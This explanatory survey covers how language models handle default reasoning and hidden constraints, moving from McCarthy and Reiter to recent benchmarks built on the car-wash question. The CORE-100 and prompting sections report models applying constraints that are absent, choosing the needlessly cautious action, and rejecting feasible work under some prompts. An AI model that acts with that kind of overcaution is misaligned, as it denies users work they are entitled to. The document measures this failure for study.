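### Retrieving a statement or having the model write one

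A program can retrieve the knowledge needed to answer a question from a knowledge base. It converts the question and every stored statement into embeddings, measures how similar each statement is to the question, and adds the statements that score above a threshold to the model's input. But similarity is an imperfect measure of relevance. Suppose the question is whether Maria can put the milk from the counter in her coffee. "People put milk in coffee" is more similar to the question than "food spoils in the heat", but only the statement about spoiling helps answer it.

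The alternative is to ask a model to write the general fact that the question depends on, then ask the question with that fact included. The model can write a statement that fits the case, and nobody needs to have entered it beforehand. But the statement may be false, or true but misleading.

Both methods can do harm. In *When More Is Less*, Akasaka and Han (2026) tested retrieval on questions about where things are in pictures, using three small models that accept images. They retrieved statements from the 2020 version of ATOMIC and varied the minimum similarity to the picture's caption and objects from 0.1 to 0.9. All three models did best with thresholds between 0.7 and 0.9. Qwen-2-VL and BLIP-3 did worse than with no added statements at a threshold of 0.2, and LLaVA-NeXT already did worse at 0.4.

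Lowering the threshold makes the statements less relevant and more numerous, so this experiment doesn't show which change hurts performance. A companion experiment suggests that quantity matters. Akasaka and Han gave the models descriptions of the scene, such as which object was closer or larger, adding them one at a time from most to least useful. Accuracy peaked with one description and generally fell as more were added, with a marked drop at around five. The models date from 2024 and have only five to seven billion parameters, so larger recent ones are probably better at ignoring unnecessary information.

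*Commonsense on Demand* (Jayaweera, Yanqui and Dorr, 2025) tested common-sense statements generated by models. The models had to decide whether a hypothesis follows from a premise, contradicts it, or does neither. If the premise describes a woman with a very big grin and the hypothesis is that somebody has shot her, the useful statement is that a person who has been shot would show distress. The models worked on 2,000 pairs from each of two datasets: SNLI, which uses short picture captions, and ANLI, whose questions were designed to fool models. They answered without a statement and with one they had written themselves. In a third condition, the researchers used the answer with the statement only if another model had rated that statement as helpful.

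| Model and dataset | No statement | Always a statement | Only if rated helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B, SNLI | 69.5% | 65.9% | 73.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b, SNLI | 76.8% | 79.2% | 85.3% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, ANLI | 63.3% | 63.8% | 67.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b, ANLI | 68.6% | 66.8% | 73.5% |

Always adding a statement made almost no difference on average, because gains on some pairs cancelled losses on others. An added statement makes a model more likely to draw a conclusion. This helps when a conclusion does follow, as with a person resting above a metro entrance, who must be near a metro station, but it hurts when the right answer is "neither". On those pairs in SNLI, gpt-oss-120b's accuracy fell from 96% to 74%. In one case the premise was that a woman was helping a girl with an experiment. The model wrote that a mother is typically a woman who helps her child, then applied this true generalisation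 backwards and concluded that the woman was the girl's mother.

Using statements selectively gained between 3.9 and 8.5 percentage points over using none, but the method can't be used as it stands because the model that rated the statements, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, saw the correct answer while rating them. A statement that led towards the wrong answer could get a low rating for that reason alone. Jayaweera and colleagues present the experiment as approximating an oracle, so the gains estimate what good selection could achieve. A plausibility model couldn't replace the rater, because it scores whether a statement is true, and the statement about mothers is true.

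Another failure concerns exceptions. A text about obtaining a birth certificate listed the members of the immediate family without siblings. After the model wrote that people typically count siblings as immediate family, it no longer answered correctly that the text excludes them. The specific text should have overridden the general statement.

### The qualification problem

General statements are hard to write because nobody can list all the conditions under which they hold, a difficulty known as the qualification problem. McCarthy's *Circumscription* illustrates it with crossing a river in a rowboat, which requires oars and rowlocks that are unbroken and fit each other. Each added condition makes the rule harder to apply, because the program has to establish that the condition holds, and people can still think of more.

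He then imagines giving somebody the puzzle of three missionaries and three cannibals who must cross a river in a boat that holds two. The solver proposes walking to a bridge. When told there is no bridge, the solver proposes a helicopter, and then a winged horse. When shown the intended solution, the solver objects that the boat might leak or that a sea monster might swallow it. The text of the puzzle doesn't exclude any of these possibilities, but reasonable people would exclude them without being told.

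To allow for exceptions, McCarthy combined a rule that a boat can cross a river unless something prevents it with the assumption that the only obstacles are those that follow from the known facts. He called this technique circumscription. The assumption is safe in a puzzle, but he would treat its result as a hypothesis at a real river.

Some people suggested using probabilities instead, since a sea monster is very unlikely. McCarthy answered that people assume the normal case before they have thought of monsters, so they have no probability to assign to them. This argument is convincing for monsters but less so for common exceptions. For example, most milk sold in shops in France and Spain is long-life, so a robot there should start from a different assumption about Maria's carton.

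### Deriving "sour" and taking it back

Reiter (1979), in *A Logic for Default Reasoning*, described default conclusions as beliefs that later observations may overturn, and proposed a logic for them. In his notation, the milk rule is:

```
Milk(x) ∧ LeftOut(x)  :  Sour(x)
--------------------------------
            Sour(x)
```

If x is milk and somebody left x out, and nothing known implies that x is not sour, then conclude that x is sour. The part after the colon does the new work. For Maria's carton, c, the reasoning goes like this (∧ means "and", ¬ means "not", and → means "if ... then"):

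```
Known:     Milk(c), LeftOut(c)
Check:     does ¬Sour(c) follow from what is known?   No
Conclude:  Sour(c)

New facts: LongLife(c), Unopened(c)
New rule:  LongLife(x) ∧ Unopened(x) → ¬Sour(x)
Check:     does ¬Sour(c) follow from what is known?   Yes
Conclude:  ¬Sour(c), and the default no longer applies
```

The program has withdrawn a conclusion without deleting any of its knowledge. Ordinary deductive logic can't do this because it is monotonic, meaning that adding premises never removes a conclusion. A proof still works after premises are added because the ones it uses are still there.

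Suppose the milk rule were an ordinary formula, Milk(x) ∧ LeftOut(x) → Sour(x). After learning that the carton is long-life and unopened, the program could prove both that the milk is sour and that it isn't. In classical logic, any statement follows from a contradiction, so the program could then prove anything. Writing the exception into the formula, so that it applies only to milk that is not in an unopened long-life carton, would avoid the contradiction. However, the program could no longer conclude that Maria's milk is sour in the original story, because it was not told what kind of carton the milk was in.

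To apply a default under Reiter's rule, the program has to establish that something does *not* follow from everything it knows. No procedure can always do that in full predicate logic, so practical systems restrict the language or stop checking after a while.

### When two defaults conflict

The standard example of conflicting defaults is Richard Nixon, who was both a Quaker and a Republican. Quakers are usually pacifists and Republicans usually aren't. Applying either default blocks the other, so the logic allows two sets of conclusions, one in which he is a pacifist and one in which he isn't. The encyclopedia article *Non-Monotonic Logic* describes a credulous reasoner, who picks one of the conclusions, and a skeptical reasoner, who draws neither.

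Some conflicts between rules can be resolved by letting information about a narrower class override information about a wider one. Birds fly and penguins don't, so Tweety the penguin doesn't fly. Similarly, the rule about long-life cartons overrides the general milk rule because long-life milk is a kind of milk. The long-life rule is also a default, since an unopened carton can still spoil if it has a tiny leak.

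Neither default overrides the other if Maria's carton stood on the unrefrigerated shelf, where shops usually keep long-life milk, but comes from a dairy that usually sells fresh milk. A skeptical robot draws no conclusion about the milk, but it still has to do something with the carton. It can choose by comparing the possible mistakes. Throwing away good milk costs about a euro, while serving bad milk may make somebody ill, so the robot should treat the milk as sour or ask Maria to smell it.

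Defaults can also conflict unexpectedly, as in the Yale shooting problem, which Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott published in 1987. Somebody loads a gun, waits, and fires it at a man. By the law of inertia, the gun stays loaded during the wait and the man stays alive, but one of these defaults has to fail. People conclude that the man dies. A simple system that only minimizes the number of exceptions can equally well conclude that the gun became unloaded during the wait and the man survived. Researchers needed years to find formalisms that reliably exclude the second conclusion.

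### Language models and defaults

A language model has no separate consistency check, and a user can state an exception in plain words. How well models handle the exception depends on the test.

Kirkpatrick and Sterken (2025), in *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave 28 models yes-or-no questions on 20 patterns of default reasoning, including the Nixon and penguin cases. In one pattern, a three-legged dog is an exception to "dogs have four legs", but the model should still infer that he is hairy. Several leading models did well, but results varied widely. Most models either confused default conclusions with strictly proven ones or read "birds fly" as "all birds fly".

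Asking the models to reason step by step often lowered their scores. Those that had scored above 75% without it lost 11 points on average, though the effect varied greatly between models. The answer key came from experts in logic, whose judgements ordinary people don't always share. Earlier experiments found that people hesitate to apply a default to something they know is exceptional in another way, such as the three-legged dog.

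*DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) tests how models handle exceptions that arrive later in a conversation. A program generates conversations about invented things such as "Kitylu", so that models can't answer from memory. Each conversation starts with general rules and then adds one fact at a time. After each fact, the model says whether the conclusion still holds and, in some conversations, whether the fact strengthened or weakened it. A formal procedure determines the correct answers.

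Nearly all nine models handled facts that supported their current conclusion better than facts that defeated it. Several correctly identified a new fact as weakening the conclusion but kept the conclusion anyway. Sadhu and colleagues call this confirmation bias. Part of it could be repetition, since a model that always repeated its last answer would be right after every supporting fact and wrong after every defeating one. Whatever the cause, a user could tell one of these models that the carton is long-life, and it could acknowledge that this matters and still advise pouring the milk away.

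Longer reasoning helped here. Qwen3-32B averaged 70.8% when it answered directly but ranked among the three best when it reasoned first. Careful tracking helps because the rules and exceptions in these conversations are all explicit, whereas everyday sentences leave more implicit.

### Formal logic against everyday judgement

In *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?*, Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2026) at Keio University tested whether models that reason at length follow formal logic where people don't. They chose ten patterns of inference from logic, philosophy and linguistics, and labelled each for whether it is valid in standard logic and whether people accept it in everyday life.

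The labels agree for four of the ten patterns and differ for the other six. In the standard logic of obligation, "you must put the milk in the fridge" implies "you must put the milk in the fridge or leave it on the counter", but people wouldn't accept that as an instruction. Conversely, people who hear "you may have cake or fruit" conclude that they may have cake, which doesn't follow in the standard logic of permission.

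The group had Gemini 3 Flash generate examples of each pattern, and people trained in logic selected 20 per pattern, 200 in all. Each model read a premise and a conclusion and answered whether the conclusion follows, with "undetermined" as a third option. Four were reasoning models, trained to produce long chains of reasoning before answering, and three were ordinary models prompted to think step by step. All seven have public weights, and the researchers averaged three runs of each. The table gives the share of answers that matched everyday judgement on the six patterns.

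| Inference | Valid in logic | Accepted in everyday life | Reasoning models | Ordinary models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| You must do A, so you must do A or B | Yes | No | 13% | 50% |
| A is false, so if A then B | Yes | No | 1% | 40% |
| You may do A or B, so you may do A | No | Yes | 36% | 80% |
| It might be A or B, so it might be A | No | Yes | 59% | 97% |
| You may do A, so you may also not do A | No | Yes | 16% | 38% |
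| It might be A, so it might not be A | No | Yes | 3% | 42% |

The reasoning models scored 100% on the four patterns where logic and everyday judgement agree. On the other patterns, the gap between the reasoning and ordinary models probably comes from the later stages of training, because it appears in two pairs of models that share a pretrained base. Olmo's ordinary version matched everyday judgement on 43% of the valid but unacceptable items, and its reasoning version on 23%. For Qwen3 the figures were 67% and 3%.

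The last four inferences in the table are defaults, like the milk rule. "You may take the train" suggests that you may also stay at home, but the speaker can cancel that suggestion by adding "in fact, you have to". A model that draws only conclusions that strictly follow will miss much of what people mean.

However, matching the everyday label doesn't prove that a model reasons well. One ordinary model rejected the step from "you ought to recycle the bottle" to "you ought to recycle it or burn it at home" partly because burning plastic is harmful. It might have accepted the same kind of step if the alternative had been harmless.

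When the researchers told the models to follow strict formal logic, six of the seven did so almost completely. Telling them to consider what people would naturally infer raised the share of everyday answers on the six patterns from 31% to 75% for the reasoning version of Olmo and from 28% to 76% for Qwen3's. OpenAI's two gpt-oss models rose from 18% and 9% to only about 50%. Ozeki and colleagues conclude that such instructions give limited control, which fits the gpt-oss models better than Olmo and Qwen3, for which two extra sentences removed more than half of the disagreement.

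The test has clear limits. Its everyday labels follow the literature and the selectors' expertise, and nobody has checked them against the judgements of many ordinary people. The question was whether one statement "follows from" another, which a careful reader could take as a question about logic. The sample did not include closed models from the leading companies. The researchers state that they did not set out to test general common sense, so the scores are weak evidence of whether these models know everyday facts.

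### Letting a solver check a model's assumptions

Another line of work divides the labour. A language model supplies the unstated assumptions, and a logic solver, a program that checks whether a conclusion follows from given premises, does the deduction. Cotnareanu, Roverato and colleagues (2026), in *Abductive Reasoning with Probabilistic Commonsense*, present the latest version, PACS. It works in steps:

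1. The language model translates the question into logical premises and a statement to test.
2. The solver checks whether the premises settle the statement. For everyday questions they usually don't.
3. The model proposes several everyday assumptions, each in English and in logic.
4. A score picks the most useful of them, the program adds these to the premises, and the solver tries again.
5. After many such attempts the program takes a majority vote over the conclusions.

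The score measures relevance. For example, suppose three yes-or-no facts about Maria's milk are open: whether it is fresh milk, whether it is sour, and whether she can drink it. That leaves 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible situations. PACS multiplies the number of situations still possible by the number of facts still open and adds 1, and it prefers assumptions that make the result small.

```
No assumptions                          8 × 3 + 1 = 25
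+ fresh milk left out all weekend sours 6 × 3 + 1 = 19
+ this milk is fresh milk               2 × 1 + 1 =  3
+ nobody can drink sour milk            1 × 0 + 1 =  1
```

Adding "milk is white" would leave the score at 25, so the program would skip it even though it is true. ARGOS, an earlier system from some of the same researchers, gave little weight to whether an assumption was useful, and true but useless assumptions sometimes misled the model. LLM-Tres, a 2024 system by Toroghi and colleagues, could combine only facts already mentioned in the question.

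The vote allows for reasonable people making different assumptions, such as whether to bring a gift to a birthday party when the invitation doesn't mention gifts, an example from Cotnareanu and colleagues. They define the right answer as the one most people would reach. If 17 of 20 attempts assume fresh milk and 3 assume a long-life carton, PACS answers that the milk is sour and estimates that 85% of people would agree.

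PACS can also withdraw conclusions, although its solver uses ordinary monotonic logic. If Maria mentions that the carton was long-life and unopened, this becomes a premise, and the model should stop proposing that the milk was fresh. This works only if the model chooses its assumptions again using the new fact. If it still proposed that the milk was fresh, the solver could detect the contradiction only if a premise stated that long-life milk isn't fresh.

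Cotnareanu and colleagues compared the methods on true-or-false questions, using Llama 3.3 70B as the language model for each. In FOLIO, a set of logic problems, they had replaced some words, for example "professor" with "teacher", so that a solver would lack a link that any reader would supply. QUAIL and CosmosQA test reading comprehension.

| Method | FOLIO | QUAIL | CosmosQA |
|---|---|---|---|
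| One chain of reasoning, no solver | 73% | 72% | 88% |
| Vote over 20 chains, no solver | 77% | 75% | 90% |
| ARGOS | 80% | 80% | 90% |
| PACS | 88% | 84% | 91% |

The margins of error are about three to four points, so PACS is clearly ahead on FOLIO, probably ahead on QUAIL, and level with the others on CosmosQA. The researchers attribute the weaker CosmosQA result to simpler questions and to mistakes in translating English into logic, which were most common on that dataset. A vote over answers from gpt-oss-120b, a larger reasoning model, scored 82% on FOLIO and 80% on QUAIL. PACS matched those scores with a language model of eight billion parameters.

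These tests score only the final true-or-false answer. They don't show whether the 85% in the milk example would match the share of real people who agree, because nobody compared the votes with a survey. Repeated samples from one model may also vary less than people do, or in different ways. The solver guarantees only that the conclusion follows from the assumptions. If all 20 attempts wrongly assume that the carton was fresh, their proofs will be valid but Maria will pour away good milk.

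## Why models fail to apply knowledge they have

A language model can know an everyday fact and still answer as if it didn't. The best-known example is from February 2026, when a Mastodon user told four chat assistants that he wanted to wash his car and that the car wash was 50 metres away. He asked whether to walk or drive, and all four recommended walking. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be at the car wash. That requirement is a hidden constraint, an unstated condition that an answer must meet to achieve the user's goal.

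### The car-wash question

The post spread widely, and within days Wunderlich (2026) put the question to 53 models in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*. Each model had to choose between "walk" and "drive" and give its reasoning. On the first try, 11 chose "drive". Wunderlich then asked every model ten more times.

| Correct answers out of ten | Number of models | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok-4 |
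| 7 or 8 | 3 | GLM-5, GPT-5 |
| 1 to 6 | 12 | Kimi K2.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| 0 | 33 | Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 |

The share of correct answers was 21% on the first try and 20% over the 530 later replies. But six of the 11 models that were right at first later failed at least once.

Models that chose "walk" usually reasoned that 50 metres is a short distance and that walking saves fuel. Some came close to recognising that the car had to be at the car wash, but still recommended walking. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that the user might have to drive the car into an automatic wash, then chose "walk". Claude Opus 4.5 suggested walking to the car wash and then driving the car through it, although the car would still be at home. Models could also give the right answer for a bad reason. Perplexity's Sonar first chose "drive" because walking burns calories, and producing the food to replace them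 supposedly pollutes more than driving 50 metres. In the ten later runs it made the same argument but chose "walk" every time.

The reasoning that the question needs is short. *Semantic Bayesian World Models* (2026) sets it out for a program that works backwards from the goal using explicit rules. In plain English, the steps are:

```
Goal:       something washes my car
Rule:       whatever washes a car is a car wash
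Rule:       a car wash and the car it washes are in the same place
Known:      the car is with its owner, not at the car wash
Conclusion: the car has to move, so drive
```

A program that works this way can't overlook the car's location, because reaching the goal depends on it. The program never uses the distance. But someone has to write the rules, and these rules imply that nobody can wash a car at home with a bucket. A language model doesn't need handwritten rules, but nothing forces it to start from the goal.

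### Is the question fair?

Some people blamed the question's wording, which doesn't specify where the car is. A listener might assume that anyone who asks about walking has a sensible reason to consider it, such as the car already being at the car wash. IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think* reports this objection and treats the question as a test of whether a model can tell what a user wants.

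People don't all answer "drive" either. Rapidata, a company that collects human judgements, asked 10,000 people the same question with the same two options, and 71.5% chose "drive". Only seven of the 53 models Wunderlich tested did better over ten runs. Some of the people who chose "walk" may have answered carelessly, and others may have read the question differently. Ambiguity explains less of the models' errors, because the reasons they gave were mostly about distance and fuel, not about the car already being at the car wash.

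Chris Hay, a scientist at IBM, says the models that fail are typically small or have their extended reasoning switched off. His colleague Marina Danilevsky adds that the question no longer works as a test, because it has been on Reddit and models have learned it. *The Carwash Test, Part II* (2026), a hobbyist's rerun from May, still found that most systems failed. However, it used the sentence "My car is dirty" and never mentioned wanting a wash, which makes the objection about wording stronger.

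If models have learned the answer, a correct reply is weak evidence of reasoning. A model might say "drive" because it has worked out that the car must be there, because it remembers the famous question, or because it tends to recommend driving whenever someone asks. Researchers can tell these cases apart by changing the question so that "drive" becomes wrong.

### Asking the question in pairs

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, write two versions of each question, one in which the hidden constraint applies and one in which a small change removes it. For example, somebody going to the car wash only to buy a gift card can walk. In another pair, replacing "couch" with "lamp" removes the constraint that the object is too heavy to carry.

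For each model they measure how often it chooses the constraint-respecting action, such as driving, in each version:

```
p_A = how often it chooses that action when the constraint applies
p_R = how often it chooses that action when the constraint is gone

selectivity        S = p_A − p_R
balanced accuracy    = (1 + S) / 2
```

A perfect model has p_A = 1 and p_R = 0, so both its selectivity and its balanced accuracy are 1. A model that always says "drive" has p_A = 1 and p_R = 1. Its selectivity is 0 and its balanced accuracy is 50%, although an ordinary test, which asks only the version with the constraint, would give it 100%. For two of the models:

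```
GPT-5.4:          S = 0.92 − 0.31 = 0.61    balanced accuracy = 1.61 / 2 ≈ 0.81
Claude Opus 4.6:  S = 1.00 − 0.18 = 0.82    balanced accuracy = 1.82 / 2 = 0.91
```

Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a constraint, but it chose the cautious action in 18% of the cases where nothing required it. An ordinary test, which counts only missed constraints, would rank it first of the ten models, whereas balanced accuracy ranks it fourth. The ordinary score exceeds balanced accuracy by half the difference between the two error rates. For GPT-5.4, which ignored a constraint 8% of the time and applied an absent one 31% of the time, that is (0.31 − 0.08) / 2, or about 11 points. All ten models applied absent constraints more often than they missed real ones, so an ordinary test would overstate the accuracy of every model.

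These scores come from the CORE-100 benchmark. Li and colleagues drafted 141 pairs with Claude's help, each containing two versions of a question, and five people judged every version. A pair stayed in only if at least four of the five agreed on the right action for both versions and two auditors confirmed that only the intended fact had changed. One hundred pairs passed, and their two versions usually differ by a word or two. Each model answered every version seven times by choosing between two options.

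| | p_A | p_R | Selectivity | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.71 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.87 | 0.93 |

Nine of the ten models were less selective than the human raters. The tenth, DeepSeek V4 Pro, was more selective, but its lead is well within the margin of error. The human score is also too high for a fair comparison, because the same people's ratings decided which questions to keep. This removed questions that confused people but not those that confused models.

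The original question may have dropped out in this way. The car-wash scenario is labelled A1-001 in the team's earlier benchmark, and A1-001 is on the list of candidates that failed validation even after a rewrite. It may have failed because raters disagreed or on another criterion, such as how natural it sounded. The people who called its wording unclear therefore have a point, but models still fail on questions where people do agree.

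### A constraint that only shifts the decision

Paired questions show whether a model's answer changes, but not how the constraint affects it. To find out, Li and colleagues took seven models with public weights, for which researchers can calculate the exact probability of each answer. They computed a score for every question:

```
score = log P(walk) − log P(drive)
```

A positive score favours walking. The experiment then varied the distance to the car wash in 14 steps, from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, and did the same for a trip to a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if the shop is near.

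If a model treated the car's presence as decisive, the distance to the car wash wouldn't affect its score, which would stay negative. No model behaved like this. Each model's car-wash curve fell in much the same way as its coffee-shop curve but was lower by a roughly constant amount. The correlation between the two curves ranged from 0.80 to 0.97.

For Qwen3-32B, for example, the score at 10 metres was 8.4 for coffee and 4.9 for the car wash. These scores are logarithms of the odds in favour of walking, which were about 4,400 to 1 for coffee and 130 to 1 for the car wash. The constraint therefore reduced the odds of walking by a factor of about 33, but the model still strongly preferred walking. It first preferred driving at 5 kilometres for coffee and at 2 kilometres for the car wash, so it would still have chosen walking for a car wash one kilometre away.

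Six of the seven models preferred walking at the distance in the original question. GPT-OSS-120B preferred driving at every distance, though its preference for walking also fell as the distance grew. It answered correctly because it only slightly favoured walking even to a coffee shop 10 metres away, at odds of about 2.5 to 1, so a modest shift towards driving was enough. When the researchers blanked out the distance in the car-wash question, all seven models moved towards driving. Blanking out the goal had smaller effects, in either direction.

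This method measures the probability of the next word before the model writes anything, so it tests immediate judgements. Results can differ when models must give their reasoning. In Wunderlich's test, which required this, GPT-OSS-120B chose "drive" in only one of ten runs.

### The constraints that models miss

The team's earlier benchmark, HOB (Heuristic Override Benchmark), has 500 prompts covering five types of hidden constraint. It shows how widely the failure occurs but is less suited to measuring selectivity, because its paired versions differ by about ten words on average and only 4 of 100 would qualify as minimal pairs by CORE-100's standard. The table gives average accuracy over 14 models on the HOB questions where the constraint applies, followed by the averages over ten models on CORE-100.

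| Constraint | Example | HOB accuracy | p_A | p_R | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presence | The car has to be at the car wash | 62% | 0.73 | 0.19 | 0.54 |
| Capability | Nobody can carry a sofa home on foot | 91% | 0.92 | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| Validity | A car with a flat tyre isn't fit to drive | 93% | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.78 |
| Scope | The petrol station doesn't repair tyres | 84% | 1.00 | 0.21 | 0.78 |
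| Procedure | The shop is closed at that hour | 82% | 1.00 | 0.28 | 0.72 |

Models applied constraints that were not there about equally often in all five groups, but nearly all the constraints they missed in CORE-100 were about presence or, less often, capability. When asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres put on a car, models said "drive" only 46% of the time on average. Across all presence questions, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were always right, while GPT-5.4 was right 47% of the time and Llama 4 Scout 28%. These figures for individual models are rough because there were only 16 presence questions.

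Presence questions may be hard partly because, in HOB, they always come with a cue about distance or speed, and the choice between walking and driving does normally depend on distance. In 19 HOB scenarios that exist in three cue strengths, such as a car wash 50 metres away, ten minutes' walk away or two miles away, average accuracy rose from 70% to 76% to 84% as the cue weakened.

Li and colleagues also added a clause that stated the prerequisite without giving the answer, such as that the couch is far too heavy to carry. Compared with an irrelevant clause of the same length about the couch's grey cover, this raised accuracy by 16 points for Llama 4 Scout and 12 for GPT-OSS-120B, but by at most 7 points for the stronger models. The weaker models could therefore use the prerequisite when it was stated, which suggests that they had failed to recall it on their own.

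### Impossible tasks with many numbers

The car-wash question contains one distracting number, while the questions in SaliTrap, a benchmark introduced in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026), contain six on average. Each of its 1,145 questions asks for a plan or calculation that rests on something impossible. In one, the user wants to know the number of trips, the cost and the best staffing for workers carrying 300 kilograms of sand over 120 metres in an open funnel, which would let the sand run out of the bottom. In others, the user wants to pay for groceries with amusement park tokens, navigate by compass in a very strong magnetic field, or study the day after tomorrow to improve the result of an exam that is already over.

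To pass a question, a model has to point out the problem and decline to produce the plan. The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, passed 54.8% of the questions. GPT-5.5 passed 45.5%, eight models passed fewer than 30%, and all 12 failed 207 of the questions. Models did worse on questions with more numbers.

Wu and colleagues selected hard questions, so these rates don't estimate how often models fail in everyday use. They tested drafts on four strong models and kept natural-sounding questions that made a model fail. When a model noticed the problem in a question, they rewrote it to make the problem less obvious. The four models included the two top scorers, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, so their answers affected which questions were used. The marking is also strict. A model fails if it says the sand will run out but still calculates the number of trips, even though this muddled reply at least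 warns the user. GLM-5.1 did something like this on 44% of the questions.

Wu and colleagues then tested whether models lacked the knowledge or failed to use it. They took the questions on which a model had noticed the problem early but complied anyway, and asked them again in other ways. In one version they removed the task and asked only whether the underlying claim was feasible, for example whether an open funnel can hold sand. Each of the four models identified the impossibility in 90% to 97% of its replies. When they kept the full question and put a gentle warning before it, Claude Opus 4.6 identified the impossibility in 60% of its replies, and the other three models did so in 90% to 99% of theirs.

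The researchers conclude that the framing of the task suppresses knowledge that the models have. The experiment supports this for the questions they repeated, but the models had already shown the relevant knowledge on those questions, which made up 13% of the benchmark for Claude Opus 4.6. On another 41%, that model had raised the problem late or not at all, and the researchers didn't repeat those questions. They also didn't ask about any feasible claims, so a model that called everything impossible would have scored 100%.

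### Looking for the constraint inside the model

Another way to check whether a model has the relevant information is to examine its internal activations, the numbers that its layers compute while processing a prompt. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, trained a simple classifier to tell from these numbers whether a question contained a hidden constraint. On scenarios it hadn't seen, the classifier was right 94.5% of the time for Qwen3-14B and 88% for GPT-OSS-20B. Both models' activations therefore differ between questions with and without a constraint, but the classifier may be detecting small differences in wording rather than the constraint itself.

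To test whether this information affects the answer, they took activations from a prompt that stated the constraint explicitly and copied them into the model as it processed the ordinary prompt. In Qwen3-14B, this multiplied the odds of the right answer by about 600 and barely affected answers to questions without the constraint. In GPT-OSS-20B, it had almost no effect. They call the failure a routing problem, meaning that the information is in the network but doesn't reach the decision. The results show that this can happen, but results that differ so much between two models are weak evidence for a general explanation.

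Researchers have found similar gaps in other areas. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) reports that a Llama model correctly identified what a character in a story knew or believed 99.4% of the time, but was right only 27.5% of the time when it had to use this to predict or judge the character's behaviour. On another test of the same kind, the gap between the two skills was at most 8.5 percentage points for any model, so the size of the gap depends heavily on the questions.

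Models can fail to apply a fact even when they are given it. *KLEAR* (2026), a set of tests in Korean, keeps the required knowledge the same and varies how much work it takes to apply it. When the researchers supplied the knowledge, seven of eight models answered at least 83% of the middle-level questions correctly, but scores on the hardest level ranged from 63% to 94%. Also telling the models how the knowledge applied to the case raised the hardest-level scores by another 3 to 15 points.

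### Do better prompts help?

In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, independent researcher Heejin Jo (2026) tested this by asking Claude Sonnet 4.5 the car-wash question 20 times under each of several conditions, varying the system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model). With no system prompt, the model never answered "drive". With a prompt stating that the user's car was parked in the driveway at home, it answered "drive" 30% of the time. With a prompt that added no facts but instructed it to describe the situation, the task, the action and the result in that order, it answered "drive" 85% of the time.

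The task step seems to have made the difference. The model had described the task as getting the car to the car wash in all 17 correct replies, and as being about the person in the three wrong ones. Each word a model writes becomes part of the input for the next word, so a model that has written "get the car there" can easily go on to write "drive".

The effect did not hold in a real product. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, put the same four steps into the system prompt of an interview-coaching program, which is more than 60 lines long. The newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 had answered correctly in all 100 runs with the short prompt. With the long one, it was correct in none of 20 runs for one user profile and 6 of 20 for another. The long prompt also included instructions to lead with specifics and keep answers short. In one reply, the model first recommended walking,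 then worked through the four steps, recognized that the car had to be there, and ended by recommending driving.

Jo argues that the other instructions made the model answer before it reasoned. This fits the example, but Jo changed the whole prompt at once, so other parts may have contributed. Jo also didn't test Claude Sonnet 4.6 without a system prompt, so it's unclear how much of its perfect score came from the four steps rather than the newer model.

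Wu and colleagues tested prompts on all 1,145 SaliTrap questions and found large gains, while Li and colleagues found almost none on CORE-100.

| Study | Instruction | Models | Questions scored | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | First check whether the task is feasible | GLM-5.1, DeepSeek V4 Pro | Impossible tasks only | Passed 57% instead of 26%, and 43% instead of 13% |
| Jo, February | Situation, task, action, result | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | The car-wash question | 85% right instead of 0% |
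| Jo, March | The same steps, alone or in a long prompt | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | The car-wash question | 100% right alone, 0% and 30% in the long prompt |
| Li and colleagues | Think step by step, list the conditions, or break down the goal | GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, DeepSeek R1, GPT-OSS-120B | Pairs with and without the constraint | Selectivity changed by between −0.06 and +0.04 |

Li and colleagues fixed their analysis before collecting data. They tested three prompts on four models, and only one of the twelve comparisons showed a reliable improvement, a gain of 0.04 for DeepSeek R1 when it broke down the goal. Six of the twelve estimates were negative.

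The studies disagree partly because they scored different things. Asking GPT-5.4 to list the necessary conditions barely changed its answers when a constraint applied, but the model chose the cautious action 5 points more often when none did. A test that didn't pair the two kinds of question would have missed this harm. The harm was much larger when Li and colleagues asked DeepSeek R1 to imagine that the most obvious resource in the question was unavailable. The model applied constraints that weren't there 31 points more often, and its selectivity fell from 0.84 to 0.53, while its accuracy on the ordinary questions stayed the same.

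SaliTrap has no feasible tasks, so nobody knows how often its prompts would make a model reject feasible ones. A rough calculation suggests that the gains are at least partly real. With the best prompt, GLM-5.1 rejected about 31 more of every 100 impossible tasks. This would mean it got better at telling impossible tasks from feasible ones, unless the prompt also made it reject just as many more of every 100 feasible tasks. That would be a very large side effect for an instruction to check feasibility first.

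The models also had different amounts of room to improve. Those in the SaliTrap and first car-wash experiments started between 0% and 26%, while the four in Li and colleagues' experiment already chose correctly in 87% to 100% of the cases where a constraint applied. But this can't explain everything, because GPT-5.4 missed about half of the presence questions. Answering those correctly would have raised its overall accuracy by about 8 points, yet none of the prompts raised it by even 1 point.

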